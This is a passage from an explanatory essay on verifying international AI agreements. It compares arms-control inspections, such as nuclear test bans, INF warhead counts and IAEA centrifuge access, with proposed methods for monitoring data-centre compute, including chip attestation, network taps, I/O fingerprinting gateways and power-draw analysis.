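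The prediction also depends on what an agreement restricts. A verifier has to tell military from civilian AI only if the agreement treats them differently. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would avoid that problem, so it would be easier to check than a ban on military runs, but it would cost developers a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that governments in the 1920s could have made hidden military vehicles easy to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost all the civilian benefits.

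Where AI falls on these scales therefore depends on which part of it a rule covers. A large data centre is easy to spot, but an observer outside can tell little about the work inside. Even a cap on all training leaves the integration problem, because one cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency. A's flaw-finder does badly on both scales because it could be the same model that a software company uses to repair its own products, running on the same chips.

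States could try to detect training without inspections, as they did with battleships. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are both prone to fail at observing each other's frontier AI development. If so, an agreement that relies only on spying seems unlikely to work for anything smaller than a very large data centre.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour. A and B could agree not to attack each other's power grids, for example, and A would not have to reveal how it finds flaws. But B would learn of a violation only after the attack.

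### Who decides how much verification is enough

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that people use claims about verification to promote the security policy they already favor, and that agreement comes when the important players at home and abroad want it. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification*, finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable limits on nuclear testing harder to reach.

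Scientists can estimate how likely a monitoring system is to miss a violation, but they can't determine scientifically how much risk a government should accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three test-ban inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements.

The American standard for verification also became stricter. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification in the 1980s as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that it should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. An agreement could meet Nitze's standard and fail Baker's even if the instruments and the other side's behaviour stayed the same.

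Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, its government could accept as much monitoring as its most sceptical faction demanded. They argue that this faction blocks a deal only because the monitoring it demands would reveal too much other information.

This is a good answer to sceptics whom evidence could satisfy, but not to people who oppose the agreement itself and use verification as an argument against it, because they can always demand more verification. Both kinds probably exist in the debate about AI. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, for example, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. Someone who holds this view might be satisfied by very intrusive inspections,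 or might decide that none would be enough.

The two explanations can also work together. Domestic politics helps set the minimum transparency a deal must provide, while fear of exposure sets the maximum a state will accept. A faction that raises the standard of proof from 0.6 to 0.9 can block an otherwise possible agreement without showing that the other side has become more likely to cheat.

Governments may also have little interest in a deal even before inspections come up. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers have had no scare comparable to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that each worries that looking too eager would let the other side demand concessions on something else. SIPRI's *Verification* describes the first nuclear disarmament dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1946, as an argument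 over how controls should relate to the goal of eliminating the weapons, so the amount of inspection was not the issue there either.

Real negotiators can miss a deal that would benefit both sides by holding out for a better share. Coe and Vaynman's model can't capture this well, because its two states always make such a deal if one exists. Recent history fits Weisiger's account at least as well as theirs. Uppsala University (2026) notes that the INF Treaty ended in 2019 and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Both treaties provided for inspections that the parties once judged safe enough to accept, although inspections under each treaty had stopped years before it ended.

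### When better monitoring is also better spying

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this research to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could still build whatever they liked, but each would have some warning of what the other was about to build.

Daley thinks both states might want an agreement if neither expected a small lead in AI to last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can usually persuade such a state to join by conceding as much as necessary on the disputed issues. In practice, a state that is behind in AI may have nothing to offer that is worth as much as the monopoly its rival expects.

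Daley mainly argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at working out other things from the same data. A series of reports about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, it might show when the next model is due. The host also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data the monitor has stored.

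A host's fear of spying can lead to monitoring that makes the fear worse. If the host provides less data because of what the monitor might infer from it, the monitor is less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof, which takes more intrusive monitoring to meet.

In the model, better analysis lets the monitor detect more with each inspection but also gain more from exploiting it. The range of possible deals could widen or narrow, depending on which effect is larger. Daley shows that it could narrow but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

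The satellites of the 1960s improved spying and still helped make SALT I possible, probably because nobody needed Soviet permission to use them. The Soviet Union lost whatever secrets the satellites could photograph whether or not it signed, so signing gave away little more. AI that analyses satellite pictures should help agreements in the same way. But when AI analyses data that a host hands over only because of an agreement, signing exposes more of the host's secrets. A state might therefore resist sharing detailed logs from its data centres much more than it resists overhead photography.

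Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer to whether the host is complying from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they weren't supposed to see would not be enough. Daley says it is conjecture whether anyone can build such a system for frontier AI computing and make it hold up against a hostile state. Even a working system would not limit what that state learns from its own spies.

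## Inspections that protected secrets, and some that failed

Arms inspectors faced the problem Daley describes long before AI data centres existed. Several treaties required them to learn one fact at a site where almost everything else was secret. Their record is a direct test of the fourth premise, that no available method can prove compliance without revealing the secret.

### Three test-ban inspections or seven

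Negotiators who wanted to ban all nuclear tests needed a way to tell an earthquake from an underground explosion. According to Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, the sensors of the time often couldn't do this, and they might miss a small explosion completely if a state set it off in a large cavern. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors every year.

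Soviet leaders feared what else the inspectors would see. In July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. But Thompson thought Khrushchev probably cared more about hiding how much weaker the Soviet Union was than the United States, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conversations.

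In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) offered something close to managed access. He accepted any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site, provided they could confirm their location and search the small area they had come to see. He admitted that a tremor might occur at a highly sensitive defence site, but wrote only that the two sides could work something out.

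The Americans had once asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year and later for 8 to 10. Khrushchev believed their negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean denied it, but he had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter. By April 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this gap "should not be impossible to resolve", in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

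The same letter describes a problem that may have been bigger, which was that the two sides had not agreed how an inspection would work. Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedure, and the Western governments wanted the reverse. A host can't judge how much an inspection would expose without knowing what the inspectors will be allowed to do. Seven escorted visits to small areas might expose less than three by a team that chose its own route.

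In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the three inspections he had offered. The American envoy, Harriman, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, but Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where they didn't need inspectors, and left underground testing legal.

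According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev had long described more than three inspections as equivalent to spying. Secrecy was clearly part of the dispute, but it may not have been decisive. By April 1963 the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that didn't let the United States keep testing below some detection threshold, and a perfect inspection procedure would not have changed their minds.

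### Counting warheads from outside the canister

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which had one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, which travelled in a sealed canister. American negotiators worried that the canister could hide an SS-20, but the Soviet Union didn't want them examining its missiles and warheads closely.

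The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution, which was to measure neutrons. Warheads emit fast neutrons, and the pattern outside a canister differs depending on whether it holds one warhead or three. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. At those inspections the team measured only the outside of each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded and processed the data.

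If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Regardless of the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and look inside.

The 50% tolerance may explain why the Soviet Union could accept this. The instrument only had to distinguish three warheads from one, so the negotiators could use a measurement too crude to reveal much about how a warhead worked. Because of the random opening, a host who had defeated the instrument still risked discovery.

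The two countries kept using the method. Under the later START treaty, the inspecting side first had to give the host a sample of nearly every piece of its equipment to buy or examine, according to the State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors used the same equipment under START and New START for a different purpose, to confirm the host's declarations that certain objects were non-nuclear.

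### Managed access at chemical plants

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have a harder job because a factory that makes pesticides may also be able to make nerve agents. Factory owners want to keep their manufacturing processes secret, and governments want to protect any military site that inspectors might ask to see.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection at any site in that country. The host has no right to refuse, but it can manage access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. It may also restrict chemical analysis to testing for chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that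 the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

These rules look like a good model for AI, but governments have barely tested them. No challenge inspection had ever taken place, according to a 2021 source that Baker and colleagues cite. Members didn't request one even after the convention's investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. A government might avoid requesting an inspection because it fears a retaliatory request, or because a cheating host that passes would look innocent.

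Routine inspections are better evidence. The convention's inspectors regularly visit chemical plants that members have declared, and companies have tolerated these visits for decades. Commercial secrecy therefore need not prevent inspection, though the owner of a declared plant has had plenty of time to prepare.

### Two hours' notice at enrichment plants

A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that releases energy in reactors and bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must verify that a civilian plant isn't making bomb-grade uranium. The owner wants to keep the centrifuges' design secret, partly because competitors could copy it and partly because another country could use it to build a bomb programme. Protecting the design therefore also serves the purpose of the inspections.

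Inspectors could measure the uranium going in and out of a plant without entering the centrifuge halls, but they might then miss a change to the pipes that let the plant enrich uranium further. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, writes that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

In the early 1980s Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany agreed on a compromise with the inspectorates. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, normally within two hours of asking. They follow an agreed route, look for changes to the pipes, and can take measurements that would reveal highly enriched uranium. Two hours gives the plant's operator enough time to cover sensitive parts, but not to rearrange the pipes and remove the evidence.

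Some of the hardest arguments were among allies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared an enrichment project, so access to the Dutch plant at Almelo could expose British and German secrets too. Walker found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. The bargaining continued after the compromise. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an IAEA official recalls negotiating with the countries involved in 1985.

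The IAEA also has a general duty of confidentiality. A protocol published by the UK government (2024) restates that the agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and limits inspections to the minimum their purpose requires. This is only a promise, and a host that distrusts the inspectors gets more protection from the agreed route, because inspectors can't leak what they never see. In the best-known theft of centrifuge designs, which did not involve inspectors, A. Q. Khan took the designs to Pakistan in the 1970s after working for a Dutch subcontractor.

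Access to a declared plant doesn't help anyone find a hidden one. For example, an opposition group exposed Iran's Natanz plant in 2002.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The US delegate, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to catch violators.

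*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Biological samples are unusually risky for a company to share because a laboratory that gets a few living cells of a valuable microbe can grow more.

The American government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. Officials described both projects as defensive research, but the government had reason to fear that inspectors might call them violations, as well as copy its secrets.

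Besides secrecy, Daley lists disputes over export controls among the reasons the talks failed, and notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The convention allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is complying can depend on why it is doing the work. Inspectors could see everything in the building and still disagree about whether the laboratory was complying. A host could then give up its secrets without proving its innocence, which is worse than the fourth premise suggests.

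### A warhead test that never records the design

Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers. If a future treaty also covers warheads in storage, an inspector will have to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning its design.

One approach puts an information barrier between the measurement and the inspector. A machine measures the warhead, hides the data and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why such a machine is hard to trust. The host must be sure that it won't leak the data, and the inspector must be sure that the host, who probably stores the machine, hasn't rigged it to show green.

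*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014) proposed avoiding the sensitive measurement altogether. Its central idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an item matches a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine.

A beam of neutrons passes through the item into a set of detectors. Different materials and shapes let different numbers of neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's insides. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the expected count, meaning whatever will bring it to an agreed total. With a total of 1,000, three detectors might look like this:

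| Detector | Preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Altered item adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 560 | 860 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

A genuine item brings every detector to about 1,000, the same total the beam would produce with nothing in the way. The inspector learns that the item matches but does not learn the figures 300, 700 and 450.

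Neutron counts vary randomly, and the size of this variation must not reveal the secret either. The host preloads the detectors by exposing them to neutrons, so the preloads vary too, and the total varies like any neutron count of 1,000, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). If the host could put exactly 700 into detector 1, the detector's total would vary by only about 17 (the square root of 300), and an inspector who saw enough repetitions could work out the secret 300 from the spread.

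The host could still cheat by bringing a fake and a preload made to match it. The inspector therefore decides at random which preload goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test. If the host has prepared one false preload, there is an even chance that it goes with the reference warhead and produces the wrong totals. In slides from 2015, Glaser puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because wrong totals show how the fake differs from the real warhead.

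Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with real neutrons. They used detectors in which neutrons form visible bubbles, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. Patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for warheads. When the pattern matched the reference, the bubble totals varied randomly around the agreed figure of roughly 1,200, as expected. Of the four fakes they tried, they easily detected a mirror image of the pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, produced a weaker signal, which chance alone would match about 1.3% of the time.

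The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it established the principle but didn't show that the method would catch a sophisticated fake warhead. Another group later compared objects using neutrons at different energies, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. An inspector using this method could learn an upper limit on the object's mass, but the host could make that limit too high to be useful by adding one or two kilograms of plutonium to a filter in the beam.

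Even a perfect version would require some trust. The inspector needs a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one she picks from a deployed missile, and confidence that nobody swaps it afterwards. The host has to follow the procedure correctly, because inaccurate preloads could expose its secret. It also has to make sure the inspector can't examine the detectors except by reading the bubbles. The test doesn't show whether the host has more warheads elsewhere.

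### Which of these conditions AI meets

In the arrangements that worked, inspectors checked facts that were not themselves secret. The Soviet Union gave away no secret when an inspector confirmed that a canister held one warhead, because it had already declared that number. A limit on the number of chips in a building could work the same way. A ban on military uses of AI would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors would have to judge what a system was for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI-enabled devices such as weapons.

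The inspectors could also measure something physical that a cheating host would struggle to fake. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use the INF neutron test to argue that no comparable test exists for AI, because researchers can't yet examine a model and show conclusively whether it will do harm. This is a strong objection to rules about how models behave, but a much weaker one to limits on training, since large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity.

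Model weights are easier to compare than warheads because two copies are exactly the same, so inspectors don't have to allow for random variation in counts or small differences in manufacturing. But this helps only if the rule requires two models to match and the inspector has a reference model to compare against. An example is checking whether a company is selling the same model that evaluators tested.

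A fixed route like the one through the centrifuge halls would protect secrets less well in existing data centres, where secret and ordinary work can share the same chips. States could partly fix this by building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, so that inspectors have less to see by accident. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities, though they still count leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

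Timing is the biggest problem in applying these methods to AI. The centrifuge rules work because nobody can rebuild a plant in two hours, and the neutron test worked because a missile's warheads stayed in place during the readings. But a data centre can switch from a forbidden training run to ordinary customer work in minutes. An inspector who arrived two hours after asking would learn only what the chips were doing at that moment, and she would need records that the host could not have altered to find out what they did last month.

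## Monitoring data centres without seeing the work inside them

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Neither has to describe what its models can do, but to check the rule, each has to learn about the other's data centres, which may also hold unreleased models, customers' data and military projects. To satisfy an inspector, the records would have to cover months of work by thousands of chips, and most of that work falls outside the agreement.

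Baker and colleagues break the checking into separate tasks. For this rule there are three:

| Task | What the verifier must observe | What else it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Check declared work | That the run happened as described, and how large it was | The model's weights, training data and code |
| Find undeclared work at known sites | How busy the chips were, and whether declared work accounts for it | When experiments start and stop, what slows the cluster down, and how much of it serves customers, researchers or the military |
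| Find hidden sites | Where the state's chips are, from the factory to the scrapyard | How many chips it has, who supplies them, and where an enemy could strike |

A cheating state has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part.

Baker and colleagues think a state gives away less by declaring which chips it owns than by declaring what it does with them, because a competitor could use stolen weights or algorithms immediately. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. The researchers want states to declare sensitive details to protected computers that run agreed tests and release little more than the result. The main methods differ in how they would get trustworthy information into those computers.

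### Security features inside the chips

Chips can produce some of the evidence themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run its basic software only if that software carries an approved signature. The software could then record which code and data each job used and which model it produced, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. This signed record is called an attestation. If the chip also counted its records, the verifier would notice if the operator deleted one.

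A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties load encrypted material into a program that both have read in advance. It is supposed to release only the program's output, so B could test A's records without seeing them.

If everything works, this method leaks less than any other and gives the most complete view of what the chips did. But the verifier has to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and in an agreement between the United States and China at least one side probably wouldn't. Confidential computing already exists, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. Its security record is poor, though. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing features. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and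 colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more modest use of the same features, in which servers around the world estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds. The method reveals only a general location, and anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat it by answering from somewhere else.

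### Recording the traffic between chips

Large training runs split the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. A network tap, a device on the cables between the chips, could copy some of this traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with the declared work. Data centres could add taps to the chips they already have. Both states could agree on one simple tap design, watch the taps being made and take random samples apart.

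Taps between servers would each handle around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so they could keep only random samples. A protected computer would then have to work out whether the samples fit the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues called an unsolved problem in 2025. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced and closely guarded hardware to add them.

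The recordings would contain pieces of models and training data, so this method collects a lot of secret material and relies on keeping it secure. The operator has to trust that the taps can't transmit anything outside the agreed channel, and the verifier has to trust that nobody has tampered with them.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a method that uses network equipment but records nothing. Inspectors could confirm that a group of, say, 128 chips has fast connections inside the group but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger exchanges that training across many groups requires. The verifier needs access to the building but not to any code, and it learns almost nothing about the work. The drawback is that the operator can't switch those chips to a large training run, even one it is willing to declare.

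### Re-running a sample of the work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To check a declared run, the verifier could pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and, starting from the earlier one, repeat the training between them with the declared data and code. If the result isn't close to the later checkpoint, the declaration is false.

The repeat would run on a small cluster that both sides secure. The verifier supplies and guards the chips so that it can trust the results, while the operator controls what leaves the building so that inspectors can't take its model. How much the verifier learns depends on how much the operator lets out. An automatic test might release one word, but human auditors who design new tests as they go need to see intermediate results.

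This method puts the operator's most valuable files in a building full of a rival's computers, so the operator has to be very confident in its control over what leaves the building. Repeating the work rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because rounding errors and differences between machines add up. The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close, and a false declaration might also pass. Researchers have proposed further checks to rule out such declarations, but had tested them only in limited experiments when Baker and colleagues wrote. Even a perfect repeat shows only that the declared work happened, not that the chips did nothing else.

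### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Most of these methods need at least one piece of equipment that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that avoids this for the recording stage. It sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world, and works as follows:

1. All traffic in and out passes through the gateway in packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
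2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's label that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither labels nor timing can carry a hidden message.
3. It computes a cryptographic commitment to the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier only these short codes. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some codes at random. The operator sends the matching contents to a protected facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same codes.

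If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of finding at least one. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much traffic the data centre handles.

Each side supplies some of the gateway's processors and monitors the other's through optical splitters, passive components that divide a beam of light so that both sides receive the signal. The operator sees every code sent to the verifier and can recompute it to confirm that the message contains nothing else. The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side can choose. Each side commits to a number before either is revealed, and the gateway then combines the two digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. For example, if one side picked 0110 and the other 1010, the result is 1100.

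The codes could leak information if they covered too little text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 of them. If each code covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could compute every possible code in advance and read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Computing each code over a hundred packets prevents this.

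Storing the traffic looks affordable. The researchers assume a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and 200 bytes of traffic per token. The operator would have to keep about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The researchers deliberately chose assumptions that overstate the storage needed, so the real figure should be much lower.

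Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared in June 2026. The researchers ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built the main components to run at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to use cheap parts and cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

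The largest remaining gap comes from the repeat in the fourth step, which has to tolerate small differences and so leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is at most about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making a model's output exactly repeatable would shrink the gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this that apparently slows its model very little.

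The gateway also checks only what crosses the boundary, so it doesn't stop undeclared work inside, and it depends on someone having made sure that the building has no other way to send a signal. These limits matter a lot for a system like A's flaw-finder, because a model's weights are an enormous file but the description of a software flaw may fit on a page. A gateway that reliably stopped A from moving a secret model might still not stop A from using it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues say the main remaining risk is hidden work combined with very short messages, which other monitoring has to deal with.

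### Reading the power supply

A power meter can help monitor a data centre without access to the operator's chips or software. In each step of a large training run, the chips compute, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at that rate.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Using five minutes of simulated readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough. With a day of readings, the program still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers tried. In small training experiments, the operator needed roughly two to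 four times as much compute to get the same result with that disguise. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

Sensors closer to the chips have worked in tests on real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring the current to a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached about 98% using the chips' activity counters, but a verifier using these counters has to trust hardware the operator controls. In both studies, the detection rate fell below 50% for some disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it back to at least 98% by adding a second test.

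In those two studies, a program learned to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on an Nvidia H200 chip and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is the most promising result of the group, but the test covered only one chip running a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector.

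Monitoring also depends on the reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. But a contaminated recording can cause the monitor to miss hidden training without any alarm. The verifier therefore needs to know what the chip was actually doing during the recording, which requires temporary access to the operator's hardware.

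Better sensors also reveal more about permitted work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites researchers who recovered the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic emissions. A meter on the building's supply reveals much less, but the rhythm it records still varies with the size of the model and the layout of the cluster, and it slows when chips overheat or network links get congested. A rival who kept the readings could probably tell when experiments started, how often they failed, and whether the cluster had a bottleneck. The readings should therefore stay in a sealed computer that reports only alarms, to protect that information and prevent it from accumulating in the way Daley fears.

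### How much computation a power meter can miss

Detecting training isn't quite enough, because the rule is about how much computation a run used. Every operation takes energy, so a verifier might hope to read the amount from the meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀

Here P is the total power used, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, including idle chips and cooling. The verifier sees only P. On Nvidia's A100 chip, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how precisely the chip stored its numbers, so the same power reading can come from very different amounts of computation.

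Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period at the declared precision:

β = the smaller of h(r₁ − r₂)/r₃ + c and (1 − h)γ

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- r₁ and r₂ are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might take. If the verifier has confirmed the precision, these are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules.
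- r₃ is the least energy that a hidden operation might take, 0.51 picojoules.
- c allows for uncertainty about P₀, and comes to about 0.26.
- γ is how many times faster than the declared work the hidden work could run, which is 2 on this chip.

The first expression is the amount of hidden work that the unexplained energy could power. It grows with the amount of declared work, because each declared operation adds to the uncertainty. The second is the amount of hidden work that would fit in the machine's spare time, which shrinks as declared work fills the machine. The worst case for the verifier is when the two are equal, at h = 0.42. Both are then 1.16 (0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 for the energy and 0.58 × 2 for the spare time).

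The figure can exceed 1 because it counts operations at the declared precision, and the chip can do less precise ones twice as fast. A cheating operator still couldn't exceed what the hardware can do. A figure above 1 means that, in the worst case, the meter doesn't help the verifier rule out anything it couldn't already rule out from the machine's spare time.

The upper bound of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every unknown takes the value most helpful to a cheater at the same time. In tests on real chips, hidden work worth up to 0.41 of capacity passed the check. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

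Each row of this table adds knowledge or assumptions to those in the rows above, which lowers the bound. The last column shows how long 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would take to reach 10^26 hidden operations at the rate the bound allows. This column only illustrates the scale, because it applies the bound for one chip to a whole cluster, and Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that this is valid.

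| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The power and the declared precision | 1.16 | 3.3 months |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | 0.34 | 11 months |
| That hidden work resembles the AI workloads tested | 0.071 | 4.5 years |
| That the chips were in use throughout, not starting cold | 0.059 | 5.4 years |

With 100,000 chips, each of these times would be a tenth as long. Even with the best bound, an undeclared run could then exceed the threshold in under seven months. An agreement that sets its threshold in operations therefore needs more precise monitoring as data centres grow.

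Only the first row describes what verifiers can currently do in practice. The energy an operation uses depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with clock speed, and no deployable method lets an outsider observe the clock reliably. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs the declared work. An antenna beside the chips might pick it up, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to future research. The third row also depends on an assumption about what a cheater would want to run, which no meter can confirm.

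All the bounds assume that nobody can tamper with the meter and that the declared work took place. The researchers measured only one model of chip, and they read its internal energy counter, not an outside meter. They also don't have a version of the formula for many chips behind one meter.

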